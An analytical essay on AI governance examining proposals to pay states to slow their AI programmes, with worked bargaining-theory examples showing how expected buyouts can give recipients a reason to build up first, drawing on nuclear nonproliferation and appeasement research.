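# Paying states to slow their AI programmes, and why it can make them speed up

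## What is being offered, and the objection to it

An offer for restraint is a benefit that one state (the provider) promises another (the recipient) on condition that the recipient slows, limits or stops part of its AI development. The benefit might be money, computer chips, access to AI models, military protection or a say in how the provider runs its own AI programme. In most written proposals the provider is the United States, often with its allies. The recipient can be almost any state, from a poor country with hardly any AI industry to China, the main American rival in AI.

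The template comes from nuclear policy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave the UN General Assembly his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. The speech eventually led to international inspections and to a treaty under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept a right to civilian nuclear power. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed something similar for AI, and other writers have worked on the same kind of trade.

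One problem with the trade is that a state that expects a bigger reward for giving up a stronger AI programme has a reason to build its programme up before it negotiates.

### Why a leading power might pay

American officials are open about their fear of a close race. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. President Trump has opposed slowing down on similar grounds (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If Bessent meant what he said, a Chinese pause would be valuable to Washington because it would remove his reason for not pausing. A March 2025 essay in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, argued instead that a closer race strengthens the case for a truce, because both superpowers could then reach transformative AI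 at about the same time and preserve the balance of power.

A rival's restraint also gives developers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). But Kumari noted that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If China agreed to hold back, they could slow down more.

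A provider might want to pay many states that will never rival it for the lead in AI. O'Keefe's worry about the spread of dangerous capabilities applies to any state that loosens its rules to attract capital and talent, or that allows the leak of a model that could help someone engineer a pathogen.

A state's AI programme may also provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, pointed out that other states become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. They proposed that Washington show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. Such an assurance costs little money and may be worth more to a frightened government than cash. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considered a world in which states hold back one another's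 AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and listed benefit sharing among the things that might turn this standoff into an agreement with verification.

Real diplomacy is at an earlier stage. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that the agenda for Bessent's November talks in Shenzhen covered safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel, and that Washington tightened its chip rules just before the talks.

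### The main proposals

O'Keefe's plan asks member states to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and work together to stop nonmembers from undercutting the arrangement. The shared benefits compensate members for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation. Recipients could choose from options including subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software, since by O'Keefe's figures the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain in 2024.

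Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) treated sharing more bluntly, as a tool of American strategy with two uses. It could draw states into a coalition on safe AI development, as in O'Keefe's plan, or it could secure the American lead so that an American project could slow down for safety work and hard decisions. For the second, the United States might give a competitor specialised AI models that help defence more than attack, in return for a credible commitment to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

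He sorted what the United States could give into four loose clusters:

- money and resources, including infrastructure and energy
- access to frontier AI
- national security benefits, up to a place under the American nuclear umbrella
- "seats at the table" where people decide how to develop and use advanced systems

Model access is the most adjustable of these. A provider could share models one to three generations behind its best, or narrow models for health care instead of general ones. It could monitor use, slow the model down, or lend computing power that can only run existing models, not train new ones. It could also keep the power to cut off access. This protects the provider but makes the gift worth less, because the recipient has to trust that access will continue, whereas cash requires less trust once it is paid.

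*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers wider ground. Much of it concerns growth and self-determination in poorer countries, where benefits can be shared without asking for anything in return. But it also describes how a leading state could make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, and how sharing might reduce the pressure to race. States race partly because losing looks terrible. If the leader credibly promises the losers a share of the money and the useful technology, losing looks less terrible, and a state that is behind may do better by cutting its own AI spending and taking its share than by gambling on a winner-takes-all contest.

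Much depends on whether potential recipients believe the offer. Dennis and colleagues expected them to be sceptical of new promises, noting that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

These plans differ in whom they pay and for what. Some offer a benefit to every state that joins and follows the rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes this kind of sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront. Others are buyouts, which offer one state a package in return for giving up a specific programme. The objection is much stronger against buyouts, because the provider has to decide what that programme is worth.

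### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguished benefit-sharing, which leaves the relative power of provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient. His examples of power-sharing are frontier model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over key decisions about frontier AI. He called the distinction fuzzy, and it is, because enough money, given irrevocably, also shifts power to the recipient.

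The line still matters when the provider asks for something large. Justen doubted that ordinary benefits would be enough if Washington decided that China had to stop developing extremely advanced AI altogether. China could worry that the United States would take the concession, break the agreement, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return. If relations were bad enough, China might even prefer to attack American data centres first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that an American-only AI project would make adversarial states fear for their security, their sovereignty and the survival of their regimes.

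An advanced AI programme is both an industry and a source of national strength. Money can replace the industry's income but does much less to replace the strength, so a state that shuts down its whole programme will want some other kind of strength in return.

That makes the offer dangerous for the provider too. O'Keefe warned that a recipient could defect and keep the shared assets, such as chips and model weights. He wanted benefits that empower recipients but are robust to defection, and he left open how to design them.

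### A few words from bargaining theory

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. For a recipient, that is what its AI programme would bring if it continued, less the cost and the danger. No sensible government accepts an offer worth less than that, so the outside option sets the minimum price. If the provider values restraint at more than this minimum, a deal can leave both sides better off. The recipient's bargaining share is the fraction of the joint gain that it receives.

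A commitment problem arises when two sides want a deal but fail to make it because one would later gain by breaking it, and the other knows this. China's fear in Justen's example is one. He thought the problem could get worse, because a state close to a decisive lead in AI might be able to break almost any promise with little consequence. He suggested that the parties could move in small, reversible steps before that point. For example, China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated.

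A bargaining chip is a capability that a state builds or keeps at least partly to trade it away. The halted programme in that example could easily become one. It insures China against American cheating, and China could also sell it a second time.

### The objection

Justen listed four risks of sharing benefits strategically. Shared technology may proliferate, selective gifts may upset the states left out, and the offer may signal that Washington regards AI as the key technology of the future. The other risk is "perverse incentives". If states believe that the United States will give them significant benefits for slowing down, he wrote, "it could paradoxically incentivize them to accelerate their AI programs to gain bargaining power."

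He gave the point one sentence, with no model of when the incentive would outweigh the cost of building and no example of a state that had behaved this way. He thought the risks on his list "seem addressable" with good policy design and diplomacy, and saw them as reasons to be vigilant rather than to drop the idea. He may be right, but he did not say what good design would be.

The objection is plausible because a stronger programme gives the recipient a better outside option, which raises the lowest payment it will accept. A stronger programme may also frighten the provider into valuing restraint more. Either way, the recipient can hope for a larger payment. A small numerical model can show, for given assumptions, whether the larger payment covers the cost of expanding the programme.

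Dennis and colleagues cited Justen's essay for the hopeful idea that sharing reduces the urge to race. Drawing on earlier models of AI competition, they also warned that technology, once shared, could narrow the gap between leader and laggard, so that the laggard thinks it could win and enters a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Justen worried about an acceleration that happens before any transfer, while the recipient is still waiting for an offer, and that could happen even if the provider only ever meant to hand over cash.

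O'Keefe's plan is less exposed to this objection than a buyout would be. It directs benefits especially to countries in the Global South and to states that would not otherwise gain from AI, and a country does not qualify for more of these benefits by building bigger data centres. The objection still partly applies, because the plan also compensates members for the burden of regulation, and a state with a large AI sector can claim a large burden.

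### Three ways to hold out for more, and plain racing

A state that expects an offer can try to raise its price by building faster. It buys more chips, trains larger models and gains capabilities it would otherwise have had later or not at all. This is the response Justen describes, and it adds directly to the danger the provider wanted to reduce.

Or the state can pretend to be further ahead than it is, which works only as long as the provider cannot check. Announcements and flattering test results are much cheaper than data centres. A bluff adds no capability by itself, but a rival that believes it may speed up in response.

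The state can also turn down a decent offer today because it expects a better one next year. Its programme then keeps growing at the same pace while the talks continue, and to outsiders the refusal looks like ordinary stubbornness.

People treat these as the same thing because all of them come from the hope of a higher price, and a government may well do all of them at once. But they need different remedies. Inspection can expose a bluff, but it doesn't deter a state whose progress is real. If anything, it helps that state prove its progress to whoever is paying.

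This differs from racing for the technology itself. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, modelled a state's choice to accelerate towards artificial general intelligence as a trade-off between the advantage of getting there first and dangers such as losing control of the system. Their model includes no reward for stopping, and its results still suggest that incentives will favour acceleration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines the related claim that each state would gain by defecting from a moratorium on superintelligence, and uses game theory to find conditions under which a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. The stakes there are also the benefits and harms of the technology itself.

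Outsiders can rarely tell the motives apart, because that depends on whether the state would have built this much, this soon, if it had expected no offer. A government would build the same data centre whether it wanted to win or to be paid to slow down, and a programme that began as an attempt to win can become a bargaining chip once someone offers money. Even acceleration right after an offer is weak evidence of motive, because by Justen's own account of signalling, the state may simply have learned from the size of the offer how valuable AI is.

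## How a reward can make a stronger programme worth building

A state that builds more in the hope of a bigger payment has to pay for the extra chips, power stations and engineers, and it will have to give up at least part of what it built once the deal is done. So the reward encourages a state to build more only if the extra payment is larger than the extra cost.

### A programme with three levels

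The numbers in this example are made up. A recipient's AI programme can be at level 0, 1 or 2. Continuing the programme is worth 2, 5 or 9 to the recipient, depending on the level. This value, V, is the recipient's outside option. The provider's loss if the programme continues, L, is 6, 12 or 20, which includes lost advantage, extra defence spending and danger. Moving from level 0 to level 1 costs the recipient 4, and moving from level 1 to level 2 costs another 5.

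Suppose nobody expects a deal. The first step would add 3 to the programme's value and cost 4. The second would add 4 and cost 5. So the recipient stays at level 0 with a programme worth 2, and the provider loses 6.

Now suppose the recipient expects the provider to buy out its programme at whatever level it has reached, with the two splitting the joint gain equally. At level 0, ending the programme costs the recipient 2 and saves the provider 6, a joint gain of 4. The reward is the 2 the recipient needs to break even plus half of the joint gain, or 4. At level 1 it is 5 plus half of 7, or 8.5, and at level 2 it is 9 plus half of 11, or 14.5.

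| Level | Worth to recipient (V) | Loss to provider (L) | Total cost of climbing | Recipient's net result without a deal | Reward | Recipient's net result with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 14.5 | 5.5 |

So the recipient climbs to level 2. It spends 9 on a programme it means to shut down and ends up with 5.5, compared with the 4 it would have had by selling at level 0. The provider pays 14.5, whereas it would have lost 6 if nobody had expected a deal.

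The provider has good reason to sign, because by then the programme stands at level 2 and paying 14.5 is better than losing 20. The harm came earlier, when the recipient began to count on the deal.

The reward only moves wealth from one side to the other, but the 9 spent on climbing is gone, so the two sides together finish at minus 9. They would have finished at minus 4 with no deal in prospect, and at zero with a deal signed at level 0, before any climbing. An early offer could therefore avoid the whole waste, if the recipient took it. The example also leaves out the danger that the programme creates while it climbs and until a deal is reached. With AI, that danger may well matter more than any other loss.

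### The general rule

Write b for the recipient's bargaining share. The reward is then V + b(L − V). This is a weighted average of what the programme is worth to the recipient and what it costs the provider, and a step up pays if

(1 − b) × (rise in V) + b × (rise in L) > cost of the step.

Without a deal, a step is worth taking if the rise in V alone exceeds its cost. Expecting a deal therefore changes the return on a step by b times the difference between the rise in L and the rise in V. This encourages building only where a step hurts the provider more than it helps the recipient. In the example, each step hurts the provider twice as much as it helps the recipient (6 against 3, and 8 against 4), so the recipient builds a stronger programme.

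Expecting a deal discourages a state from taking steps that do more good than harm. For example, an AI system for hospitals might add 6 to V, add nothing to L and cost 5. A state that expects no deal would build it, but a state that expects to sell its whole programme at an equal split would not, because it would get back only 3 of the 6. A tool for cyberattacks might be worth nothing to the recipient, add 12 to the provider's loss and also cost 5. A state that expects no deal would not build it, but a state that expects a buyout would, because the tool would raise the payment by 6. So a buyout that covers a whole programme can change what a state builds as well as how much, shifting it towards systems that the provider fears.

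Whether the recipient builds a stronger programme depends on b. In the example, the full climb from level 0 to level 2 raises V by 7 and L by 14 and costs 9, so it is worthwhile only if 7 + 7b is more than 9, which means b must be above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Below that, the recipient stays at level 0. Taken alone, the first step requires b above 1/3 and the second requires b above 1/4. If b is 26 percent, a state at level 0 would not start, but a state that had already reached level 1 for other reasons would go on to level 2.

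Bargaining theory usually assumes an equal split. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, traced this assumption to two classic arguments, by John Nash in 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, then derived the equal split from a simpler model. In that model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that the talks break down. The side more averse to risk gets a smaller share. A provider terrified that AI talks will fail would presumably get the smaller share too, which would raise b.

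At the other extreme, the provider makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It needs to offer only a little more than V, b is close to zero, and the prospect of a deal adds almost nothing to the recipient's reasons for building. Sechser used a game like this in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* to study threats between states, and warned that bargaining models are very sensitive to small changes in their rules. Governments can usually make a counteroffer, so a provider should not rely on having all the bargaining power.

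More formal support for the idea that the way a deal divides the gains affects what people build beforehand comes from *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002). It models two sides with claims to the same land. Each side first divides its people between making guns and productive work, and no contract can limit the guns. The two sides then share out the land by a rule both knew in advance, but either can fight instead.

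One of the rules, "split the surplus", gives both sides an equal gain over what they would expect from fighting. More guns improve a side's prospects in a fight, so they directly increase its claim, while the loss of productive work shrinks the surplus for both. Another rule, "equal sacrifice", makes each side fall the same amount short of the best result it could have hoped for. Guns help only indirectly under this rule. When the two sides are alike, they arm less under equal sacrifice and both do better. When they are very different, as a provider and a recipient of AI buyouts often would be, Anbarci and colleagues found that neither rule was clearly better.

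The follow-up paper *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* added gains from trade to the earlier analysis. It again found that the more a rule responds to what each side would get from war, the more the sides arm. But if the gains from trade are large enough, at least one of the rules can support peace without any arming. A recipient that earns a lot from dealing with the provider may likewise have less use for a threatening programme, though neither paper is about AI or buyouts.

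### When a state has this incentive

The recipient in the example foresees the deal, gets a larger reward for a stronger programme, recovers more than it spends on building, and is not punished for building. It would not strengthen its programme if any of these conditions failed.

An offer can influence a state's earlier decisions only if the state thinks it might come, but the state doesn't have to be certain of a deal. If it sees some chance of one and expects to keep its programme otherwise, that chance multiplies b. With an equal split, the climb in the example is worthwhile if the chance is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. A proposal in a think tank's paper is unlikely to create that much confidence, but a government that had already bought out a few programmes might.

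In climate talks, everybody foresaw the deal, because the Kyoto and Copenhagen agreements left binding commitments to a later negotiation. Countries tend to emit too much before such a deal anyway, because each hopes that others will do the cutting. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole argued that delay does more harm than this free-riding alone, because countries also try to strengthen their position for the coming talks. Their result is theoretical, but an AI buyout has a similar structure, in which a country damages what the agreement is meant to protect so that it can bargain better over protecting it.

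A stronger programme will usually bring a larger reward if the two sides bargain over the price after the recipient has built it. Sechser compared coercion between states to a lawsuit. A plaintiff who is very likely to win in court, or whose legal costs a wealthy third party is paying, can get a better settlement without going to trial. He also found that a state making threats has reason to demand less when it thinks its target is highly resolved. An AI programme can similarly strengthen a recipient's bargaining position. If the provider instead fixes one payment in advance, whatever the level of the programme, building more will not raise it.

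The extra reward also has to cover the cost of building. In the example it does so narrowly, since the climb brings in an extra 10.5 and costs 9. If building were a fifth more expensive, the recipient would stay at level 0. Making chips or electricity more expensive for the recipient therefore weakens the incentive to build, even if it could never stop a determined programme.

Economists know this problem from business. In *Entry for Buyout* (1988), Rasmusen showed that a new firm can profit from entering a market where it could not otherwise make money, because it can threaten to keep prices low unless the established firm buys it out. Established firms sometimes build spare capacity so that the prospect of low prices will deter newcomers. If buyouts are possible, that capacity can work against the firm that built it.

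Buyouts can also have benefits in business. Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024) noted in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* that the hope of selling out may give a start-up more reason to innovate, though they consider this entry-for-buyout logic incomplete. A regulator may welcome the extra innovation, but in AI it is a problem because the provider of the buyout is paying for less of it.

Punishment can cancel the whole effect, because a state that strengthens its programme may face sabotage, an attack or tighter export controls before anyone offers it a deal. The recipient in the example gains only 1.5 by climbing, so a one-in-ten chance of losing more than 15 in an attack would keep it at level 0.

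A well-meant offer can make matters worse by removing this fear. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) studied a similar effect in peace talks in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*. In their model, two players each decide secretly whether to pay to arm, then bargain over a prize that war would partly destroy. Without talks, and as long as arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the players fight only when both have armed, so the risk of meeting another armed player discourages each from arming.

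Direct talks let the players tell each other how strong they are and sometimes settle when they would otherwise have fought. For any given amount of arming, this makes war less likely. But it also makes arming safer, so players arm more often, until the risk of a fight again cancels the advantage of being armed. In this model, war ends up more likely overall than it would have been without the talks.

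Meirowitz and colleagues found a form of mediation that avoids this. The mediator hears each side separately, then proposes a settlement, and sometimes keeps a strong player from learning that its opponent is weak. The strong player then accepts less favourable terms, which reduces what a weak player could gain by pretending to be strong or by actually arming. This result depends on arming being secret. They left open whether inspections would lead to more arming or less, which matters for AI because a state can easily hide what runs inside its data centres, though not the data centres themselves.

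The same thing may happen when outsiders promise to help the weaker side. Meirowitz and colleagues cite evidence from Kuperman (2008) that the expectation of humanitarian intervention has emboldened weak groups to start conflicts with stronger opponents. In a later paper, *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022), Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues concluded that natural forms of intervention are largely self-defeating because of the incentives they create, although some other forms do better. A provider that offered a buyout instead of threatening sabotage would take a similar risk, because it would pay the recipient for its programme while also making the programme safer to build.

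### A state that would build at full speed anyway

The result changes if the programme is worth 2, 7 or 13 to the recipient and all the other numbers in the example stay the same. The steps now add 5 and 6 and still cost 4 and 5, so the recipient builds to level 2 whether or not it expects a deal. If the provider then offers an equal split, it pays 16.5 and avoids a loss of 20. The recipient nets 7.5, compared with 4 without a deal. Because the reward caused none of the building, the objection to it no longer applies.

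The RAND model suggests that great powers in a race could already be moving as fast as they can. A government that already buys every advanced chip it can get, for example, cannot speed up. If Washington believes that China is in this position, it has little reason to worry that an offer would make China go faster.

Even a state already running its programme at "full speed" can usually still respond to the reward, though. If it can't get more chips, it could move the ones it has from harmless work to frightening work, as with the hospitals and the cyberattacks. When more chips become available, it could also expand further than it would have wanted to if no one were offering to pay it to slow down.

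For states at the other end, building is so expensive that no plausible reward would cover it. The incentive has the most effect on states in between, which could build much more but find it not quite worth the money. In the original example, each step falls short of being worthwhile by only 1. Several middle-sized countries with capital and cheap electricity probably fit this description better than China does, and a provider that thinks only about its main rival could overlook them.

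### What the other states learn

Every government with an AI programme would be watching the first buyout. If the provider pays one state to slow its programme, others may build up their own so that they get paid too.

A version of this worry has long shaped thinking about concessions, and its modern form comes from a puzzle about a chain store. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a monopolist with branches in many towns and one possible competitor in each. The store threatens a price war against anyone who enters. If everybody knows what the store stands to gain and lose, the threat is not credible. In the last town, there are no later competitors to deter, so the store gives in. Everybody can foresee this, so a price war in the town before would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

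In 1982 two teams of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, solved this problem by assuming a small chance that the store is a tough one that enjoys price wars. An ordinary store can then gain by fighting early, because the other competitors may mistake it for a tough one. Giving in once would show that it is ordinary, and all the others would enter. Applied to states, this is the reputation argument against concessions, and many people think the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler proved it right.

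In the best-known reply, *Rational Appeasement* (2004), Treisman pointed out that fighting uses up resources, so a state that fights the first challenger may be too weak to deter the second. In his model, a central power that may be strong or weak faces two challengers in turn. Each challenger can pay the centre or refuse, and the centre can fight a refusal or accept it.

Suppose that observers put the chance of a strong centre at 80 percent and that each fight costs 1. If fighting doesn't weaken the centre and the payment at stake is between 1 and 4, Treisman's formulas have a possible outcome in which even a weak centre would fight the first challenger to protect its reputation. The challenger knows this and pays. Now suppose that one fight halves what a strong centre can win in the next. That outcome is no longer possible, but for the same range of payments there is another, in which the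 centre gives in to the first challenger and the second backs down. The second challenger learns nothing from seeing the centre give in, because a strong centre would have done the same, and the centre has kept the strength to fight.

Treisman's main historical case is Britain at the end of the nineteenth century. Britain gave way to the United States in a dispute over the Venezuelan border in 1895–96, and later over a Central American canal and the border of Alaska. But when French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down, even though on the chain-store logic Britain's retreat over Venezuela should have encouraged other rivals to press their own claims.

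Spain under Philip IV did the opposite and fought almost everywhere for the sake of its reputation. Its campaigns in Italy drew money away from the Netherlands, where funding for Spanish forces fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch attacked more. Treisman did not offer either case as a test of his argument, and he acknowledged that in many situations his model allows for both standing firm and giving in. Which one happens then depends on what the players believe about each other.

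His reply is a good answer to the claim that any concession looks weak, but a weaker one to the objection against AI buyouts. Giving in saves resources in his model, whereas a buyout spends them, and chips or cash given to one state are not available for the next. His challengers also have fixed characteristics, so they can decide whether to challenge but can't first build themselves up to get gentler treatment from the centre.

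This second gap matters because Treisman also found that the centre should demand less from challengers who can fight at little loss to themselves. That advice is sensible when challengers can't change how much they would lose by fighting, but when they can, it gives them a reason to reduce those losses.

A watching state can have reason to build even if it doesn't think the provider is weak. In the three-level example, no one doubts anyone's resolve, and the recipient still climbs. The watching state learns from a buyout that such offers are real and roughly how much they pay. With an equal split, climbing was worthwhile if the chance of a deal was above 57 percent. If a payment to a neighbour raises a government's estimate of that chance from 40 to 70 percent, that government starts to build.

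Treisman's argument that observers should generalise only between cases with similar stakes and costs helps to identify who will draw this lesson. He was unconvinced by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility around the world depended on Nicaragua, assuming Nicaragua was a low-stakes case. He had more sympathy for Margaret Thatcher's fear that losing the Falklands without a fight would invite challenges in Gibraltar and Belize, because the stakes there were similar. By the same reasoning, a country with no hope of building a frontier programme would learn very little from a buyout of China's, but every government that could afford a modest programme would notice if another state were paid to give one up.

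A state that has been paid may also come back for more. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, models a single challenger who makes a small attack and may follow it with a larger one. Waiting helps the defender find out whether the challenger wants more. If the defender is firmly enough committed to punishing the larger attack, letting the small one pass can be a sign of strength. In another outcome of the model, a strong defender punishes at once, so conceding reveals that a defender is weak. This suggests that a first payment does less harm if everybody can see that the provider has much to lose by agreeing to a second.

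Having many potential recipients might even discourage states from building programmes in order to be paid to stop. Rasmusen's paper on buyouts in business found that several possible entrants can discourage entry, presumably because there is little point in paying one firm to leave if another will take its place. Similarly, a provider might refuse to pay any state if many could build the same thing, and states that understood this would have no reason to build in the hope of payment. But this works only if one programme can replace another. If each new programme adds its own danger, the provider gains something from every buyout, so every state can hope to be paid.

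## Waiting for a better offer

In the three-level example, the reward for giving up a level-0 programme was 4, based on the assumption that the programme would stay at level 0 if the talks failed. But a recipient that can climb to level 2 in a few years, sell for 14.5 and finish with 5.5 has no reason to accept 4, even though that may be a fair offer for its current programme.

Political scientists have modelled this choice for nuclear weapons programmes, and two of their models seem to conflict. In one, a state turns down an early offer and keeps building because it expects a better offer later. In the other, the provider pays early and the state never builds.

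### Early deals, late deals and a gap in the middle

The first model comes from Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018). In it, one state is pursuing nuclear weapons and a second wants to stop it. An earlier model by Bas and Coe describes what happens if the two states make no deal. The first state can invest in a weapons programme, and the second sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the second state finds out. The second state attacks only when it thinks the weapon is imminent. Sometimes it waits too long and the weapon takes it by surprise, and it may also attack by mistake.

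The 2018 paper examines when a deal can prevent all this. Its first answer is that the two states can make a deal only if costly conflict would occur without one. This fits the idea of a joint gain, because avoiding the conflict gives them something to share.

The second answer is that deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other state believes it is close to success. They are unlikely in between. Early deals rely on the threat of sanctions, and late ones on the threat of immediate conflict.

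A made-up example illustrates why deals might work early and late in a programme but not in the middle. Suppose the recipient would gain 2 by breaking a deal if its programme is rudimentary, 6 if it is half finished and 12 if it is nearly finished. It would lose 4 from sanctions and 20 from an attack. The provider is willing to impose sanctions at any stage, but it would attack only to stop a nearly finished programme. Sanctions are therefore enough to deter cheating early on, and the threat of attack is enough near the end. In the middle, the recipient would gain 6 by cheating and lose only 4, because it knows the provider isn't ready to attack. So nobody can trust its promise to stop, even if it would like to make one.

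Bas and Coe found that a late deal has to be more generous than an early one, even though the threat behind it is harsher. This is presumably because the state is giving up a weapon it almost has. A state that expects the generous late offer therefore refuses the early one and carries on with its programme, which is their most important result for AI buyouts.

A state that waits for a better offer is holding out rather than speeding up its programme, but the provider still loses its chance of an early deal. The provider then has to get through the middle period, when no deal is likely and the programme keeps growing. With nuclear weapons, that period could end in a surprise bomb or a war, and with AI it could also end in an accident.

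Bas and Coe found support for their predictions when they tested them against the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes. I expect that record to be better evidence about when deals happen than about why states refuse them.

A state that turned down an offer may have been waiting for a better one, but it may also have wanted the weapon itself or distrusted the promise. A provider that expected a refusal might never have made an offer, so historians would have no refusal to count.

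### Paying for what a programme could become

In 2009, William Spaniel watched President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel expected power politics to doom such buyouts and set out to write a paper proving it, but he recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) that the mathematics showed he was wrong.

His opening chapter, *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, criticises earlier theories for looking only at whether a state could afford nuclear weapons and avoid being attacked while it built them. If a state can do both, its opponents have a reason to offer it something in exchange for stopping.

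The main model, in the chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, has no final round. In each round the provider can offer concessions, and the recipient can accept them or pay to build weapons, which would shift power in its favour. The provider can also start a preventive war, attacking now to stop the recipient from becoming stronger later.

If the threat of preventive war is credible, or if weapons are too expensive, the recipient doesn't build and the provider pays nothing. Between these cases, the recipient can credibly threaten to build. The provider then immediately makes concessions in proportion to what the programme is worth, and the recipient accepts them at once.

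The recipient receives concessions for a programme it never builds. The deal lasts because the recipient would start building if the concessions stopped. Both sides would then lose the savings from not spending on weapons.

In the three-level example, this saving is the 9 that the recipient would have spent on climbing. The table compares the outcomes if the recipient climbs and if the provider pays the recipient at level 0.

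| What happens | Recipient ends with | Provider loses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects a deal and the programme stays at level 0 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| The recipient climbs to level 2 and sells | 5.5 | 14.5 | −9 |
| The provider pays 5.75 at level 0 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 0 |
| The provider pays 10 at level 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With any early payment between 5.5 and 6, the recipient does better than it would by climbing, and the provider does better than it would if the programme stayed at level 0.

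But the recipient may get more than 6. The provider gains from any early payment below 14.5 if it is sure that the recipient will otherwise climb and sell. An equal split of the 9 they save would give the recipient 10, much more than the 4 it would get for a level-0 programme with no prospect of growing.

An early payment therefore prevents the waste and danger of building, but the recipient still profits from the threat to build. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of Spaniel's model, similarly argues that a state that could go nuclear does better than it would if nobody thought it could.

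The post also explains why a recipient might not want building to be too cheap. If climbing in the example cost nothing, the recipient could climb, sell and keep the full 14.5. The provider would then have to pay at least 14.5 for an early deal, so it would gain nothing by paying early. In Spaniel's model, very cheap weapons can also give the provider a reason to attack. The recipient benefits most if building is cheap enough to be a real threat but expensive enough that the recipient would rather not build.

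The provider's response also depends on how much weapons would strengthen the recipient. It doesn't take the threat to build them seriously if the gain would be slight, and it may prefer attacking to paying if the gain would be enormous. Similarly, a government that thought a rival's AI programme would soon give it a decisive advantage might try sabotage before offering money.

### Keeping the deal going

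A single early payment wouldn't work in the example. The recipient could take 5.75, start a new programme the next day, take it to level 2 and sell it for 14.5. It would end up with 11.25.

The provider can avoid this by paying in instalments. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a payment of 0.575 every year, forever, is worth 5.75 today. If the recipient breaks the deal, the payments stop and it gets the 5.5 from climbing and selling. It faces the same choice every year and always does slightly better by keeping the deal.

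Some evidence from nuclear policy suggests that lasting benefits work better. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compared common ways of stopping nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2012. Policies that offered an enduring commitment to cooperate were the most effective at getting states to reverse their programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of making things worse. But governments don't choose these policies at random. They may offer cooperation to states that were already willing to stop and save coercion for the most determined.

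The recipient also has to believe that the provider will keep paying. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that the United States must make sure countries receive the benefits promised for nuclear restraint. It suggested that Congress and the executive branch consult more closely on such deals, to make later sanctions less likely to violate them. An AI deal that depended on yearly payments would have the same weakness. If the recipient expects the next president to cancel it, the 0.575 a year is worth much less than 5.75, and climbing looks better again.

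A provider that expects to become stronger has a similar credibility problem. It may pay today because it isn't in a position to attack, but if it will be able to attack in three years, the recipient can't be sure the payments will continue. The recipient may then build while it still can. Spaniel devotes a chapter to changes in the credibility of preventive war and uses the origins of the Cold War as his example.

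Both sides must also be able to see the recipient's potential. Suppose climbing would cost the recipient 9, but the provider thinks it would cost 12. On the provider's estimate, climbing and selling would bring in only 2.5, so an offer of 4 looks generous. The recipient will turn it down. Stating its real cost may not convince the provider, because a recipient whose cost was 12 would also have reason to say 9, so it may start building just to prove its point.

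The provider may do best to offer more than a high-cost recipient would accept. An offer of 5.5 costs it 5.5 with either kind of recipient. If it offers 4, a high-cost recipient accepts, but a low-cost one climbs and later costs the provider 14.5. The higher offer is cheaper on average if the chance that the recipient can climb at low cost is more than one in seven.

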